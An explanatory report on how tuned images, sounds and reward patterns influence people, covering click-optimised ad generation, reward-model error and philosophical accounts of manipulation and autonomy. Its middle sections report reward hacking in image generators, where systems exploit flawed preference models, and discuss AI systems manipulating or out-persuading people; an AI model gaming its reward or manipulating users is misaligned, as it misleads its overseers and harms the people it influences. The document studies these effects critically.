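# How Machine-Generated Images, Sounds and Rewards Can Influence People Without Argument

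## What machine-generated stimuli are and how they are tuned to people

Machine-generated stimuli are images, sounds, videos, altered faces and patterns of reward that a computer makes or changes, and that influence people by means other than words. Advertisers chose pictures for their effect on buyers long before computers could make them, but software can now produce thousands of versions of one picture, estimate how people will respond to each, keep the best and repeat. Part of the subject is called visual persuasion. *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?* (2025), in its instructions to human raters, describes this as the use of images to influence cognition, emotion and behaviour.

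A picture of a cold drink contains no argument for buying it. Deliberation means weighing reasons before believing, wanting or choosing something, and an influence bypasses deliberation when it affects a person without engaging their ability to do this. Experiments are the main way to find out whether tuned stimuli can change what people want and do in this way. If they can, what would be wrong with it is a question for philosophy and law.

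### The tuning loop

Take an invented seller of bottled lemonade who needs a picture for an online shop. The seller goes through five steps.

1. An image generator produces 1,000 pictures of the same bottle, with different light, backgrounds and amounts of condensation on the glass.
2. A response model, which is a model trained on human data that stands in for people and predicts how they will respond, gives each picture a score.
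3. The seller shows shoppers the twenty pictures with the highest scores.
4. The shop records each picture's click-through rate, the share of times it appears that end in a click.
5. The seller uses those clicks to retrain the response model, the generator or both, and goes back to step 1.

This is the tuning loop. Its core fits in one line:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x \in X} f(x, u)$$

Here *X* is the set of available stimuli, *u* is a person, *f(x, u)* is that person's predicted response to stimulus *x*, and *x\** is the stimulus with the highest predicted response. The response can be a click, a rating of how attractive a picture is, a choice between two products, or activity in some part of the brain. A response model that predicts brain activity from what a person sees or hears is called an encoding model.

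*CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes such a loop, built at the Chinese online retailer JD.com. For each product, a language model writes two descriptions of a background, and an image generator adds each background to a real photograph of the product. A response model then predicts which of the two pictures would draw more clicks, and the researchers retrain the language model to favour the description behind that picture. They had trained the response model on 1.15 million pairs of advertisements. Both advertisements in a pair showed the same product, because different products, such as a water bottle and an office chair, attract very different numbers of clicks whatever the picture looks like.

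The same design works for video. In *CutAgent* (2026), a model drafts eight video ad plans for each product. The plans are ranked by a score that gives 60% of the weight to the predicted level of clicks, 25% to correct formatting and 15% to variety among the plans.

The *u* in the formula often matters less than one might expect. The response model at JD.com takes in the product's pictures and facts such as its title and category, but nothing about the individual shopper, so it predicts the response of an average customer. Tuning to a particular person is a further step, and evidence that a loop works on average does not show that anyone has taken that step.

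### Why a high score can mislead

The prediction *f* is the sum of the real response, *r(x, u)*, and a prediction error, *e(x, u)*. A seller who picks the picture with the highest *f* is therefore selecting partly for a high *r* and partly for a high *e*. The more candidates there are, the more *f* is likely to overestimate the response to the chosen picture.

How much this matters depends on the accuracy of the response model, which is low for clicks. The model that Chen and colleagues built chose the more-clicked picture in 58.6% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. General-purpose AI models of the time did about as well as guessing. Suppose, in the lemonade example, that scores and real click rates both follow bell curves and that the response model orders 58.6% of pairs correctly. The correlation between score and real click rate is then about 0.27. The top-scoring picture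 of 1,000 would be some 3.2 standard deviations above average in score but only about 0.9 above in real click rate, so nearly 200 of the other pictures would probably have done better. This estimate is rough because Chen and colleagues tested on pairs with a clear difference in click rate, which makes the model look more accurate, while noise in the click counts makes it look less accurate.

One remedy is to collect real people's responses sooner. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Creatives with Clicks*, also working with JD.com, judged response models too inaccurate to train on. They used a model to generate edits to existing advertisements, put the edited pictures online and retrained the model on 68,704 pairs of edits ranked by actual clicks. Their own response model reached 59.56% accuracy, so predicting clicks from pictures had hardly improved since Chen's team tried it.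 But real feedback is slow and expensive to collect, and a single test took a week and about 20 million showings.

A worse problem, called reward hacking, appears when the generator trains against the response model for a long time. The generator increasingly produces whatever the response model overrates. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes reward hacking in image generation as scores going up while humans judge the pictures to be worse. According to *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), standard models of human preference put too much weight on bright lighting, high contrast, sharp detail and the presence of people. In one example, the prompt asked only for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, but the tuned generator added a person and still got a high score.

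Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained one generator on several response models in turn. Training on predicted human preference produced over-saturated colours, and distortions such as duplicated limbs or a human body merged with a bear's head appeared with every response model they tried. They then assembled 202 pairs of pictures, with a visible flaw in only one picture of each pair. A widely used predictor of aesthetic ratings scored the flawed picture higher in 118 pairs. At JD.com, tuning produced mismatched scenery, such as a sports background behind cosmetics. Advertising professionals judged that product and background fitted together in 84.2% of pictures before tuning and 59.7% after five rounds of it. An added training term that tied the background to the product held the figure at 79.8%.

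Finally, *f* can accurately predict the wrong response, such as how much people like an image when the goal is to get them to click on it. Zhang and colleagues compared four automatic judges of image quality with real clicks and found that the judges' ratings did not match the clicks. Edits suggested by Google's Gemini ranked lower on looks than those from a simpler model trained on clicks, but they raised clicks by 5.52%, compared with 1.29% for the simpler model's edits.

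### Generated, altered and selected stimuli

The loop can run over three kinds of material, which correspond to different sets *X* in the formula. If the stimulus is generated, *X* is everything the generator can produce. If it is altered, *X* contains only versions close to a real original, such as the seller's own photograph with heavier condensation, or a live face on a video call with a filter that widens the smile. If it is selected, *X* is a list of things that already exist, such as the million videos a social media feed picks from.

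Much advertising combines generated and existing material. The JD.com pictures in 2025 placed a generated background behind a real product, and the 2026 system altered finished advertisements. The distinction still matters when interpreting evidence. If a feed holds someone's attention for an hour, the cause may be human-made videos in a well-chosen order, which would not be evidence about the effect of generated ones. Order and timing can also be the stimulus. If the lemonade seller hands out discount coupons at unpredictable moments, and software chooses those moments based on when customers come back, the seller has tuned a pattern of reward without changing any picture.

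### Persuasive technology before image generators

The idea of building computers to influence people is about three decades old. According to MIT Technology Review (2010), B. J. Fogg coined the word "captology", for computers as persuasive technology, in 1993 as a graduate student in experimental psychology at Stanford University. The field was still small in 1998, when *Persuasive Computing* (Fogg, Bedichevsky and Tester) counted just over 40 people at a meeting on the subject, about half of them from industry.

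Fogg (1998), in *Persuasive Computers*, defined persuasion as "an attempt to shape, reinforce, or change behaviors, feelings, or thoughts", which doesn't require words or arguments. Fogg held that computers persuade as tools, as social actors and as media, and that a medium can carry sensory content such as live video and simulated worlds as well as text. Most of the examples were benign, such as a heart-rate monitor and a CD-ROM that praised children for eating vegetables. The first of the ethically doubtful examples was a computerised slot machine whose animation and narration made gambling more compelling, so that the casino gained while the player lost money and time. Speaking to MIT Technology Review, Fogg later praised a pill-bottle cap that uses escalating lights and music to remind patients to take their medicine, and said such caps raised compliance from 50% to between 80% and 90%.

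The definition requires intent. A rainstorm makes people buy umbrellas, but it doesn't persuade them, because no one meant it to. Fogg argued that machines have no intentions of their own, so a computer counts as persuasive only through the intentions of the people who create, distribute or adopt it. The book *Persuasive Technology* also ties persuasion to intentions, not outcomes. A tuning loop fits the definition, though a little awkwardly, because the lemonade seller intends to get more clicks but nobody intends the heavier condensation that produces them. The seller may never learn that condensation was the reason.

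Fogg also advised researchers to measure behaviour before attitudes, arguing that behaviour is harder to change, matters more in practice and does not depend on self-reports. A click meets all of those conditions but is still a very minor behaviour, so it helps to say exactly what sort of change an experiment found.

### Levels of effect and kinds of unawareness

A stimulus can affect a person at five levels.

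| Level of effect | The lemonade picture | A possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The bottle looks colder or larger | Judgements of temperature or size |
| Feeling | The picture is pleasant to look at | Ratings of pleasure |
| Desire | The shopper wants a lemonade | Reported craving, or the price the shopper would pay |
| Single choice | The shopper clicks or buys | Clicks and purchases |
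| Lasting preference | Weeks later, with no picture in sight, the shopper still picks this brand | Repeated choices after a delay |

An effect at one level does not guarantee an effect at the next. People click out of curiosity on things they do not want, and they admire pictures of food without getting hungry. Influencing a single choice can be especially unlikely to create a lasting preference. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), an AI system chatted with people who could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The conversation raised donations by about 21 pence on average compared with a neutral chat. When the researchers offered a new donation decision about four and a half months later, they detected no effect.

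The other scale concerns what the person fails to notice. Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues (2023), in *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*, gave a narrow and a broad definition of subliminal influence, both of which *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes. On the narrow one, the person is unaware of the stimulus. The broad one covers influence where the person is likely to remain unaware of the attempt, of how it works, or of its effects on decisions, values and beliefs. Adapted to images and sounds, this gives four things a person may miss:

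- the stimulus itself, if the lemonade flashes up too briefly to see;
- the change made to it, if the shopper sees the bottle but not that software has added condensation;
- its purpose, if the shopper takes a tuned picture for an ordinary snapshot;
- its effect, if the shopper gets thirsty and never connects the thirst with the picture.

Most adults know what an advertisement is for, but that knowledge does not tell them whether a particular one has worked on them. In the sections below, "subliminal" has only its narrow meaning.

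Every experiment described later can be placed on both scales, and each can also be judged by whether the tuned stimulus beat the best ordinary one. Some engineers build a version of that comparison into their goal. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025), which applies the loop to advertising copy, trains its generator to maximise the expected value of ctr(*y*) − ctr(*y*ₕᵤ), the click-through rate of the machine's text minus that of the text a human wrote for the same item.

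What a result means depends on the baseline. The edited pictures of Zhang and colleagues drew 6.86% more clicks than the originals, in relative terms. Suggestions from Gemini, which had no training on the retailer's clicks, had already achieved a 5.52% gain, so the tuning accounts for at most 1.34 percentage points. Isolating the effect of tuning requires a comparison in which everything else stays the same. Even if an advertisement beats its earlier version, it may not beat the best photograph a good studio could take. Fogg gave a related warning in the 1990s that when a program outperforms a pamphlet, the result applies to that program and that pamphlet, and shows very little about computers and print in general.

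### Manipulation, rational persuasion and the evidence from text

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on advanced AI by more than 100 experts, distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion. It defines manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal "without their full awareness or understanding". Rational persuasion uses honest and rational arguments, so that the person authentically endorses the resulting belief. The report calls this distinction contentious in practice. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) describes a disagreement among philosophers over whether manipulation must be intentional.

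The lemonade picture doesn't fit either category well. It offers no argument, so it is not rational persuasion. If the shopper knows that a seller tuned it to make people thirsty, and gets thirsty anyway, it is hard to say what they are unaware of. From here on, this report uses "manipulation" more broadly to mean any influence that is neither rational persuasion nor force, and leaves open what makes such influence manipulative.

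The large body of recent research on AI persuasion is mostly about words. In the studies that Bengio and colleagues review, participants generally rate their agreement with a statement before and after reading AI-written text or talking with a chatbot. Their agreement often shifts by around 10 percentage points, and AI systems are at least as persuasive as non-expert humans. There is much less evidence from outside the laboratory. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments covering 18,978 conversations and found that AI also beat elite competitive debaters, by 4.6 points.

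These numbers can't be used to predict the effect of pictures, because the AI systems' advantage came from the number of factual claims they made. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held an AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, the count fell to about 12 and its lead over specially coached debaters disappeared. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. A picture of a bottle makes hardly any claims, so any effect it has on a shopper comes about in some other way, and the text results give no reason to expect that effect to be strong or weak.

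Participants in these conversations were paid and typically spent 14 minutes reading and replying, whereas people only glance at an advertisement, though perhaps many times. Most text studies measure agreement with a proposition, but a stimulus could make someone want a lemonade without changing any of their opinions.

Text is not a clear case of persuasion by reasons either. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and they acknowledge that people may have taken the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Some of a fluent chatbot's effect may therefore bypass deliberation too, in which case words and pictures differ only in degree. Finding out how much pictures, faces and rewards can influence people requires experiments that test them directly.

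## Philosophical arguments about influence that bypasses deliberation

Suppose an experiment showed that adding condensation to a picture of a bottle makes shoppers buy more lemonade. Whether the seller had manipulated them would still be an open question, because the answer depends on what manipulation is. The broad sense of the word, any influence that is neither rational persuasion nor force, takes in a good deal that nobody objects to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, gives the example of dressing up for a job interview. Philosophers have tried to say which of these influences deserve the criticism that the word usually carries, and one popular answer leads to a short argument against tuned stimuli:

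1. An influence is manipulative if it bypasses a person's capacity to weigh reasons (the bypassing premise).
2. Pictures, sounds, faces and patterns of reward offer no reasons, so they can influence people only by bypassing that capacity (the no-reasons premise).
3. Therefore tuned stimuli that influence people manipulate them.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the idea behind them is common in AI research. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents a tool for exposing manipulation by language models, describes manipulation as often covert and as using emotional and cognitive weaknesses to get past deliberative scrutiny. But the argument does not depend on tuning. If it is sound, it applies equally to a seventeenth-century painting of a bowl of lemons that makes a viewer want a lemon. Anyone who thinks the tuning loop makes a moral difference needs a further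 argument.

### What counts as bypassing

In the strictest sense, influence bypasses a person's rational capacities only if they play no part in it. Moti Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, lists these capacities: revising beliefs by the rules of logic, comparing options against one's own beliefs and values, adjusting these in the light of new information, and acting on the result. Gorin's examples of a complete bypass come from thought experiments. In one, a man called Black can control the events in Jones's brain and so determine what Jones chooses. In another, a dean hires psychologists to brainwash an academic into working harder. Subliminal advertising would be another example if, as people commonly (and probably wrongly) imagine, a hidden message to drink Coke could drive behaviour without any deliberation.

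Influence that bypasses deliberation is surely manipulative, but hardly any picture bypasses it. A shopper who sees a picture of a wet bottle still looks at the price, remembers the drinks in the fridge and decides whether to buy.

On a looser reading, an influence bypasses reason whenever it works by non-rational means. This reading covers the wet bottle, but under it the bypassing premise counts too many influences as manipulative. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking are not obviously manipulative, even for a viewer who learns nothing new from them. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) adds testimony and rules of thumb as further examples. People usually accept what a credible source tells them without consciously checking it, and they often choose the option they recognise, which is sensible when the options they recognise tend to be better. Neither habit involves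 conscious deliberation, yet appealing to them need not be manipulative.

So the argument uses "bypassing" in two senses. The bypassing premise is plausible if the word means shutting reason out, but the no-reasons premise is plausible only if it means something much weaker. A defender of the argument would have to find a sense in between that makes both premises true.

Gorin's Election case suggests that manipulation can work through people's reasoning. Jones, a candidate for president of the United States, needs the votes of religious conservatives and regularly quotes Scripture in public, despite privately being very sceptical that God exists. Some conservatives vote for Jones because of the quotations. Jones has plausibly manipulated them, but the strategy depends on their ability to reason. They infer from the quotations that the candidate is like them and treat that as a reason to vote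 for Jones. Quoting Scripture would be pointless if they couldn't draw that inference. A generated photograph of Jones praying could work in the same way without words.

One can reply that Jones subverts the voters' reason instead of bypassing it. Gorin gives counterexamples to several versions of this reply. In one version, subverting reason means stirring up a state of mind that interferes with it, as when officials frighten the public before proposing a security law. But a doctor who wants a patient to decline a treatment can manipulate the patient by exploiting a bias that already exists, truthfully saying that 10% of patients do not survive the treatment instead of saying that 90% do. In another version, subverting reason means keeping it from doing its job. Gorin's counterexample is a candidate who cares only about global warming and wins by adopting whatever other policies are popular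 and arguing for them persuasively. Gorin stipulates that these policies are also the right ones, so the voters respond correctly to good reasons. The candidate still seems to have manipulated them by choosing the policies purely for their effect.

Gorin shows that people can manipulate without bypassing reason, which doesn't refute the premise that whatever bypasses reason manipulates. But it does weaken the premise indirectly, because if the same fault appears in a campaign that works entirely through good arguments, bypassing is probably not what makes manipulation objectionable. Gorin's cases also mean that the lemonade seller can't prove innocence by showing that shoppers thought carefully about the picture before they bought.

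### Pictures as evidence, and emotions that answer to reasons

The premise that influence without argument gives people no reasons is false as a general claim. A photograph of a hotel room is evidence about the room, and a traveller who books after looking at it has weighed a reason. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* lists pictures and displays of emotion, alongside words, as ways of helping someone act on reasons they recognise. Even false evidence goes through deliberation. If a seller uses an image generator to add condensation to a picture of a bottle stored in a warm warehouse, a shopper who infers that the drink will arrive cold has reasoned from bad information. The problem is then the falsehood, as it would be with a false sentence.

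Feelings are harder to classify, but many of them also respond to reasons. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) points out that emotions can fit a situation or fail to fit it. Anger at a friend for cancelling a picnic, for example, is out of place if the friend couldn't avoid it. Noggle also draws on the philosopher Ronald de Sousa's idea that emotions direct attention, as when fear makes people notice an approaching tornado. Noggle gives the example of a vivid description of starving children in Rwanda, meant to make the listener give their suffering its proper weight. He calls this non-rational moral persuasion and denies that it is manipulative. A picture that arouses a fitting emotion could help a person weigh reasons properly in the same way.

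The Daisy advertisement, a famous American political advertisement from 1964, shows how hard it can be to tell whether an appeal to emotion is manipulative. It showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, and a voice-over hinted that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. Noggle (2021) notes in *Manipulation in Politics* that people often treat it as a model case of manipulation, although it is difficult to find anything deceptive in its appeal to fear. If Goldwater really was likely to start a war, fear was a reasonable response, so nobody can judge whether the advertisement was manipulative from the footage alone.

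The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that anyone who treats emotions as responses to reasons still has to say which emotional appeals are manipulative, which is close to the question the idea of bypassing was meant to answer.

Some stimuli still seem to offer nothing to weigh. A slow tune in a shop is not evidence about the goods. If a picture makes a shopper thirsty, the thirst is a reason to buy a drink, even though the picture didn't offer one. Unlike fear, thirst isn't a judgement that can be mistaken.

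A reward can give someone a reason to act, as a discount coupon does for returning to a shop, but the unpredictable timing of rewards gives no such reason. Noggle holds that conditioning can produce a desire without changing any belief, and retells a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Skinner's students supposedly agreed to pay attention only when he stepped towards the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway.

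### Hidden influence and pressure

Perhaps influence that bypasses deliberation is troubling because people do not notice it. In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued that manipulation is hidden influence. In a passage that Noggle quotes, they explain this as influencing people "in a way they aren't consciously aware of" and could not easily become aware of. This gives a middle sense of "bypass", since people cannot consciously weigh what they do not notice. It also fits tuned images, because the image that a tuning loop selects may look like any other picture.

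Klenk asks what exactly has to stay hidden for an influence to count as manipulative. A shopper can miss the stimulus, the change to it, its purpose or its effect. If hiding the fact that software made an image is enough, every unlabelled generated image is manipulative, including a harmless birthday card. If an unnoticed effect is enough, a vast range of ordinary influences are manipulative too, because people seldom know all the causes of their choices.

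Open influence is a harder case. Klenk argues that an estate agent who bakes cookies before a viewing, so that the house smells like a home, manipulates buyers even if they know the trick. The example comes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Similarly, some websites make it exhausting to cancel a subscription, a design known as a "roach motel", and their customers are often aware of it.

Defenders of the hidden-influence account can deny that these cases are manipulation. According to *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024), Susser and colleagues would class open influence as either coercion or persuasion, perhaps persuasion by bad reasons. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) similarly classes an influence the person knows about as persuasion if they meaningfully assent to it and coercion if they do not. Neither label fits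 a buyer who smells the cookies, knows why they are there, disapproves, and likes the house more anyway.

The view that manipulation must be hidden also raises a practical worry, because labeled influence would not count as manipulation. A company could tune a picture as aggressively as it liked, print a notice in the corner and leave viewers to resist the influence themselves. Klenk objects that this shifts the burden from manipulators to the people they target.

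Another view is that manipulation is pressure too weak to count as coercion, such as nagging or a guilt trip. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who is unconvinced about a drug but takes it because refusing would be awkward and upset the doctor. Most philosophers who discuss pressure treat it as only one form of manipulation. It can hardly be the only form, because a con artist can manipulate people without pressuring them. The idea has little application to pictures and sounds, because people can ignore a photograph of a drink without penalty. Patterns of reward can carry a penalty, for instance if an app erases a month of saved points after one missed day.

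Counting influence as manipulation if it fits any one of several accounts would catch more cases. Klenk points out that it would also include each account's false positives, and that a remedy for one kind of manipulation, such as a disclaimer, may do nothing about another.

### Trickery and the influencer's own standards

In Noggle's 1996 account, manipulating people means trying to lead them astray by moving their "levers" of belief, desire and emotion away from the ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that matter for the decision at hand. Desires should match what a person believes there is most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to what is important. Tempting someone counts as manipulation, even if done openly, because the tempter aims to make a desire stronger than the person's judgement supports. A car advertisement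 that contains no lies also counts if it tries to create the impression that the car will make its owner the epitome of youth and sex appeal.

This trickery account handles pictures better than the bypassing account does, because whether an influence is manipulative depends on what it is meant to bring about, however it works. A psychologist who uses conditioning to give patients desires that match the patients' own beliefs about what they should do is practising therapy, while someone who uses the same technique to instil a craving that a person has no reason to have is manipulating that person. The musical pill-bottle cap that Fogg praised would not count as manipulation if its designers want patients to act on their own belief that they should take their pills.

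Noggle lets the influencer decide what the ideal setting is. There may be no objective standard, since reasonable people disagree about when anger is called for, and influencers often don't know the other person's standards. This choice also makes manipulation parallel to lying, because people lie when they assert what they believe to be false, even if it turns out to be true.

Oddly, Noggle's account implies that an advertiser who sincerely believes everyone has most reason to drink lemonade, and who uses every visual trick to make them thirsty, does not manipulate anyone. Noggle accepts this kind of result in a footnote, but he doubts that such advertisers exist and adds that their methods may be wrong for other reasons.

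Werner argues that the trickery account goes wrong in much worse cases. In one, a racist school principal talks down to a student from an oppressed group to frighten her, sincerely believing that fear is the right state for her. On the trickery account, the principal probably does not manipulate her. In another, Egon believes that other people are in their ideal state when they serve his interests, so on this account he can deceive and exploit them without ever manipulating them.

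The account also errs in the opposite direction. If the principal is encouraging and helpful one afternoon out of professional habit, the account counts this kindness as manipulation because it moves the student away from a supposed ideal.

Werner also doubts that the account can guide someone who wants to behave well. It requires influencers to follow their own ideals while judging what is ideal for someone else. If they imagine themselves, otherwise unchanged, in the other person's place, they ignore that person's needs and values, but if they adopt all of that person's values, they give up their own ideals. An advertiser who tunes a picture for millions of strangers faces an extreme version of this problem. Noggle later proposed objective standards for questions of public policy, but Werner replies that this leaves an ethical concept and a policy concept without a systematic link.

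### Carelessness about revealing reasons

A school cafeteria manager puts the healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. The manager isn't trying to make them fall short of any ideal. The manager wants them to eat well and does not mind whether they see why they should. Klenk argues that this sort of indifference is what all manipulation has in common, and states the account as two conditions. An influencer who fails either one is manipulating:

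- if the method had not revealed reasons to the other person, the influencer would have chosen a different method;
- if the influencer had chosen a method, that method would have revealed reasons.

A method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to do what reasons support because they recognise those reasons. Klenk describes a politician who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about it. The arguments reveal reasons, but the politician would have used another method if it had won more votes, and so fails the first condition. Klenk has called this fault carelessness, negligence and indifference at different times. None of these terms means sloppiness here, since a manipulator may plan every detail.

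A tuning loop fails the same condition almost by design, because it selects pictures only for predicted response, not for whether they tell the shopper anything relevant. Even if it picks the wet bottle, it would have picked an uninformative picture with a higher score instead. Tuning therefore makes a moral difference on this account, though it made none in the bypassing argument. A photographer can choose a picture because it shows what the drink is like, but a loop that maximises only clicks cannot. A seller could come closer to meeting the condition by first discarding every picture that misrepresents the product, although Klenk asks for more than accuracy.

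Klenk's account counts many kinds of influence as manipulation. If two shops displayed the same accurate photograph with the same effect on customers, only the shop that chose it to get clicks would be manipulating them. By this standard, lovers often manipulate each other, and parents manipulate small children. Klenk accepts these consequences and holds that manipulation is wrong only where the context calls for persuasion instead. A marketer whose poster sets out the actual benefits of a new medicine does nothing wrong, even without caring about the ultimate aims of everyone who reads it. But if so much manipulation is innocent, a critic who calls an advertisement manipulative must still argue that shops owe their customers reasons in order to show that it is wrong.

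### Manipulation without intention

The lemonade company could make shoppers thirsty without anyone there intending to. Klenk describes a similar case in web design. A/B testing software shows visitors different versions of a page and can automatically adopt the most successful one. That version may contain a deceptive design that the site's owner never asked for. The owner wanted sales and did not intend to trick anyone, so the design is not manipulative under the trickery account.

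The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several possible responses to such cases. One is to drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional. Another is to keep it and conclude that automated systems do not manipulate, or do so only in a looser sense. A third is to locate the fault in a lack of care, either in how the system operates or in how its designers worked. Cases involving only people also cast doubt on the requirement. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who show her too little attention. The presents look like an attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, though Joan has no conscious intention of doing so.

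Carroll and colleagues characterise manipulation by AI systems along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Their definitions of incentive and intent do not require a system to have a mind. A system has an incentive to influence something if its actions can affect its reward through that thing. In the lemonade loop, for example, the picture can affect the shopper's thirst, which can affect whether they click, which affects the reward. A system may never act on an incentive, for instance because it has had too little training. It has intent, in their sense, if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.

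They discuss several ways to make this precise. Under one, modelled on criminal law, a system intends a result if it has alternative actions, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from the result. By this test, the lemonade loop intends the clicks, because it has many pictures to choose from and it records clicks, predicts them and gains from them. It neither observes nor predicts thirst, so it does not intend the thirst, even though thirst may be how the picture works and is what a shopper might complain about.

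Another test for intent is whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. If shoppers came to prefer dry bottles, retraining would gradually remove the condensation from the generated images, but an image generator that nobody retrains would keep adding it. By this test, any intent belongs to the whole retraining loop and not to the generator.

Carroll and colleagues do not settle on a definition of manipulation. A definition that didn't require intent would cover a system that stumbles on a harmful trick once while trying things at random. Requiring intent would mean measuring it, and researchers have not agreed on how to do that. Carroll and colleagues add that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems in any case. They also argue that the time span matters, because no single recommendation can make a person addicted, but a system that optimises over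 many steps could do so gradually.

Klenk's account extends to machines more easily than accounts that require an intention to mislead. One can also restate it without mental terms by asking what a feature is for. On this version, a "watch next video" button is manipulative if it exists to keep people watching and not to reveal reasons to them.

Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that generated output invites people to experience it as if an agent had produced it, whether or not they believe one did. Viewers could then see goodwill in a generated smile that expresses none. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception and manipulation than people ordinarily apply to one another.

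### Four cases

Four hypothetical cases show how much the accounts differ. In each, a company tunes the stimulus to increase sales without telling its customers, and it succeeds.

- A cinema flashes a picture of lemonade too briefly for anyone to notice, and more people buy a drink.
- A shop plays slow music at an ordinary volume, and customers linger and buy more.
- A restaurant retouches a photograph so that a burger looks larger and juicier than the one it serves.
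- A lender puts a generated face beside a loan offer, having picked it from thousands because a response model predicted that people would trust it.

| Is it manipulative? | Subliminal flash | Slow music | Retouched burger | Trustworthy face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing | Yes | Only on the loose reading | No, it gives deliberation false evidence | Only on the loose reading |
| Hidden influence | Yes | Yes, if customers could not easily notice its effect | Yes, if they could not easily spot the retouching | Yes, if they could not easily discover its purpose |
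| Pressure | No | No | No | No |
| Trickery | Yes, if the cinema thinks viewers have no good reason to want the drink | Only if the shop thinks the extra purchases are a mistake | Yes | Yes, if the lender thinks the trust is undeserved |
| Carelessness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The music is the hardest case because customers hear it, it gives them no false information, and the shop may think that lingering does them no harm. Anyone who objects has to argue either that the effect is hidden in some important way or that a shop should not choose music merely because it increases sales.

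If the loan terms are fair and the lender is honest, the customers' trust happens to be deserved. But the face is not evidence of either, since the software would have picked the same face for a dishonest lender.

The accounts also call for different kinds of evidence. The bypassing and hidden-influence accounts depend on things that experiments can show, such as whether people noticed a stimulus and whether it changed their choices without changing their beliefs. The trickery account depends on what the company believed, which internal documents might reveal but experiments on customers cannot. The carelessness account requires examining the objective that the loop maximises, which its engineers have usually written into the code.

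### Why it might be wrong

Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong. An interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden seems justified. More philosophers hold that there is a presumption against manipulation, which other considerations can sometimes outweigh or cancel.

The simplest explanation of that presumption is that such influence harms people, as it does the diner who pays for a disappointing burger. Harm can't be the whole explanation, because many people would still object to a subliminal flash that made them eat more vegetables.

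Another explanation of why manipulation is wrong is that manipulators treat people as things. The philosopher Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator sees reasons as "causal levers" and cares only whether they work. The formula for the tuning loop fits this description, since the person appears in it only as an input to a function. But predicting and maximising a person's response cannot be wrong in itself. Carroll and colleagues mention systems that choose the order of mathematics exercises so that students learn more. Such a system is useful only because it influences students, and a student could ask for it.

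Sophie Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right, not because it is manipulation. On this view, the retouched burger might infringe a right not to be deceived, but it is hard to name a right that the slow music infringes.

Many philosophers say that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's ability to govern their own life. Sarah Buss objects that manipulated people still make their own choices. A shopper who buys lemonade because a picture made them thirsty has made a choice, but it is less clear that the desire behind it was their own.

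## Philosophical arguments about when an induced desire is a person's own

While browsing an online shop, Ana sees a picture of a wet bottle of lemonade that a tuning loop picked from 1,000 pictures. She had not been thinking about drinks, but now she craves a lemonade and buys one. Whether the craving is her own is a separate question from whether the seller manipulated her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), autonomy requires desires that belong to one's authentic self and do not simply come from outside.

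The answers can differ. A heatwave could give Ana the same craving without anyone manipulating her, and a seller could try hard to manipulate her without changing her desires.

### Three tests of one craving

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 test depends on what Ana thinks of the craving, not where it came from. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as drink lemonade. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular first-order desire to move them to act. Course notes from Pomona College explain the difference with Frankfurt's example of a doctor who wants to know how addicted patients feel. The doctor wants to feel the craving but doesn't want to take the drug, and so has a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

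Frankfurt illustrated the test with three addicts, and Ana could resemble any of them. If she has given up sugar and wishes the craving would not move her, she is like the unwilling addict, who takes the drug against his own will. If she is delighted to want a lemonade on a hot afternoon, she is like the willing addict and buys the drink freely. The third addict is a "wanton", who never considers which desires to act on. Few people have a view on whether they want to want lemonade, so most shoppers are probably closest to the wanton, as they would be if the sun had made them thirsty.

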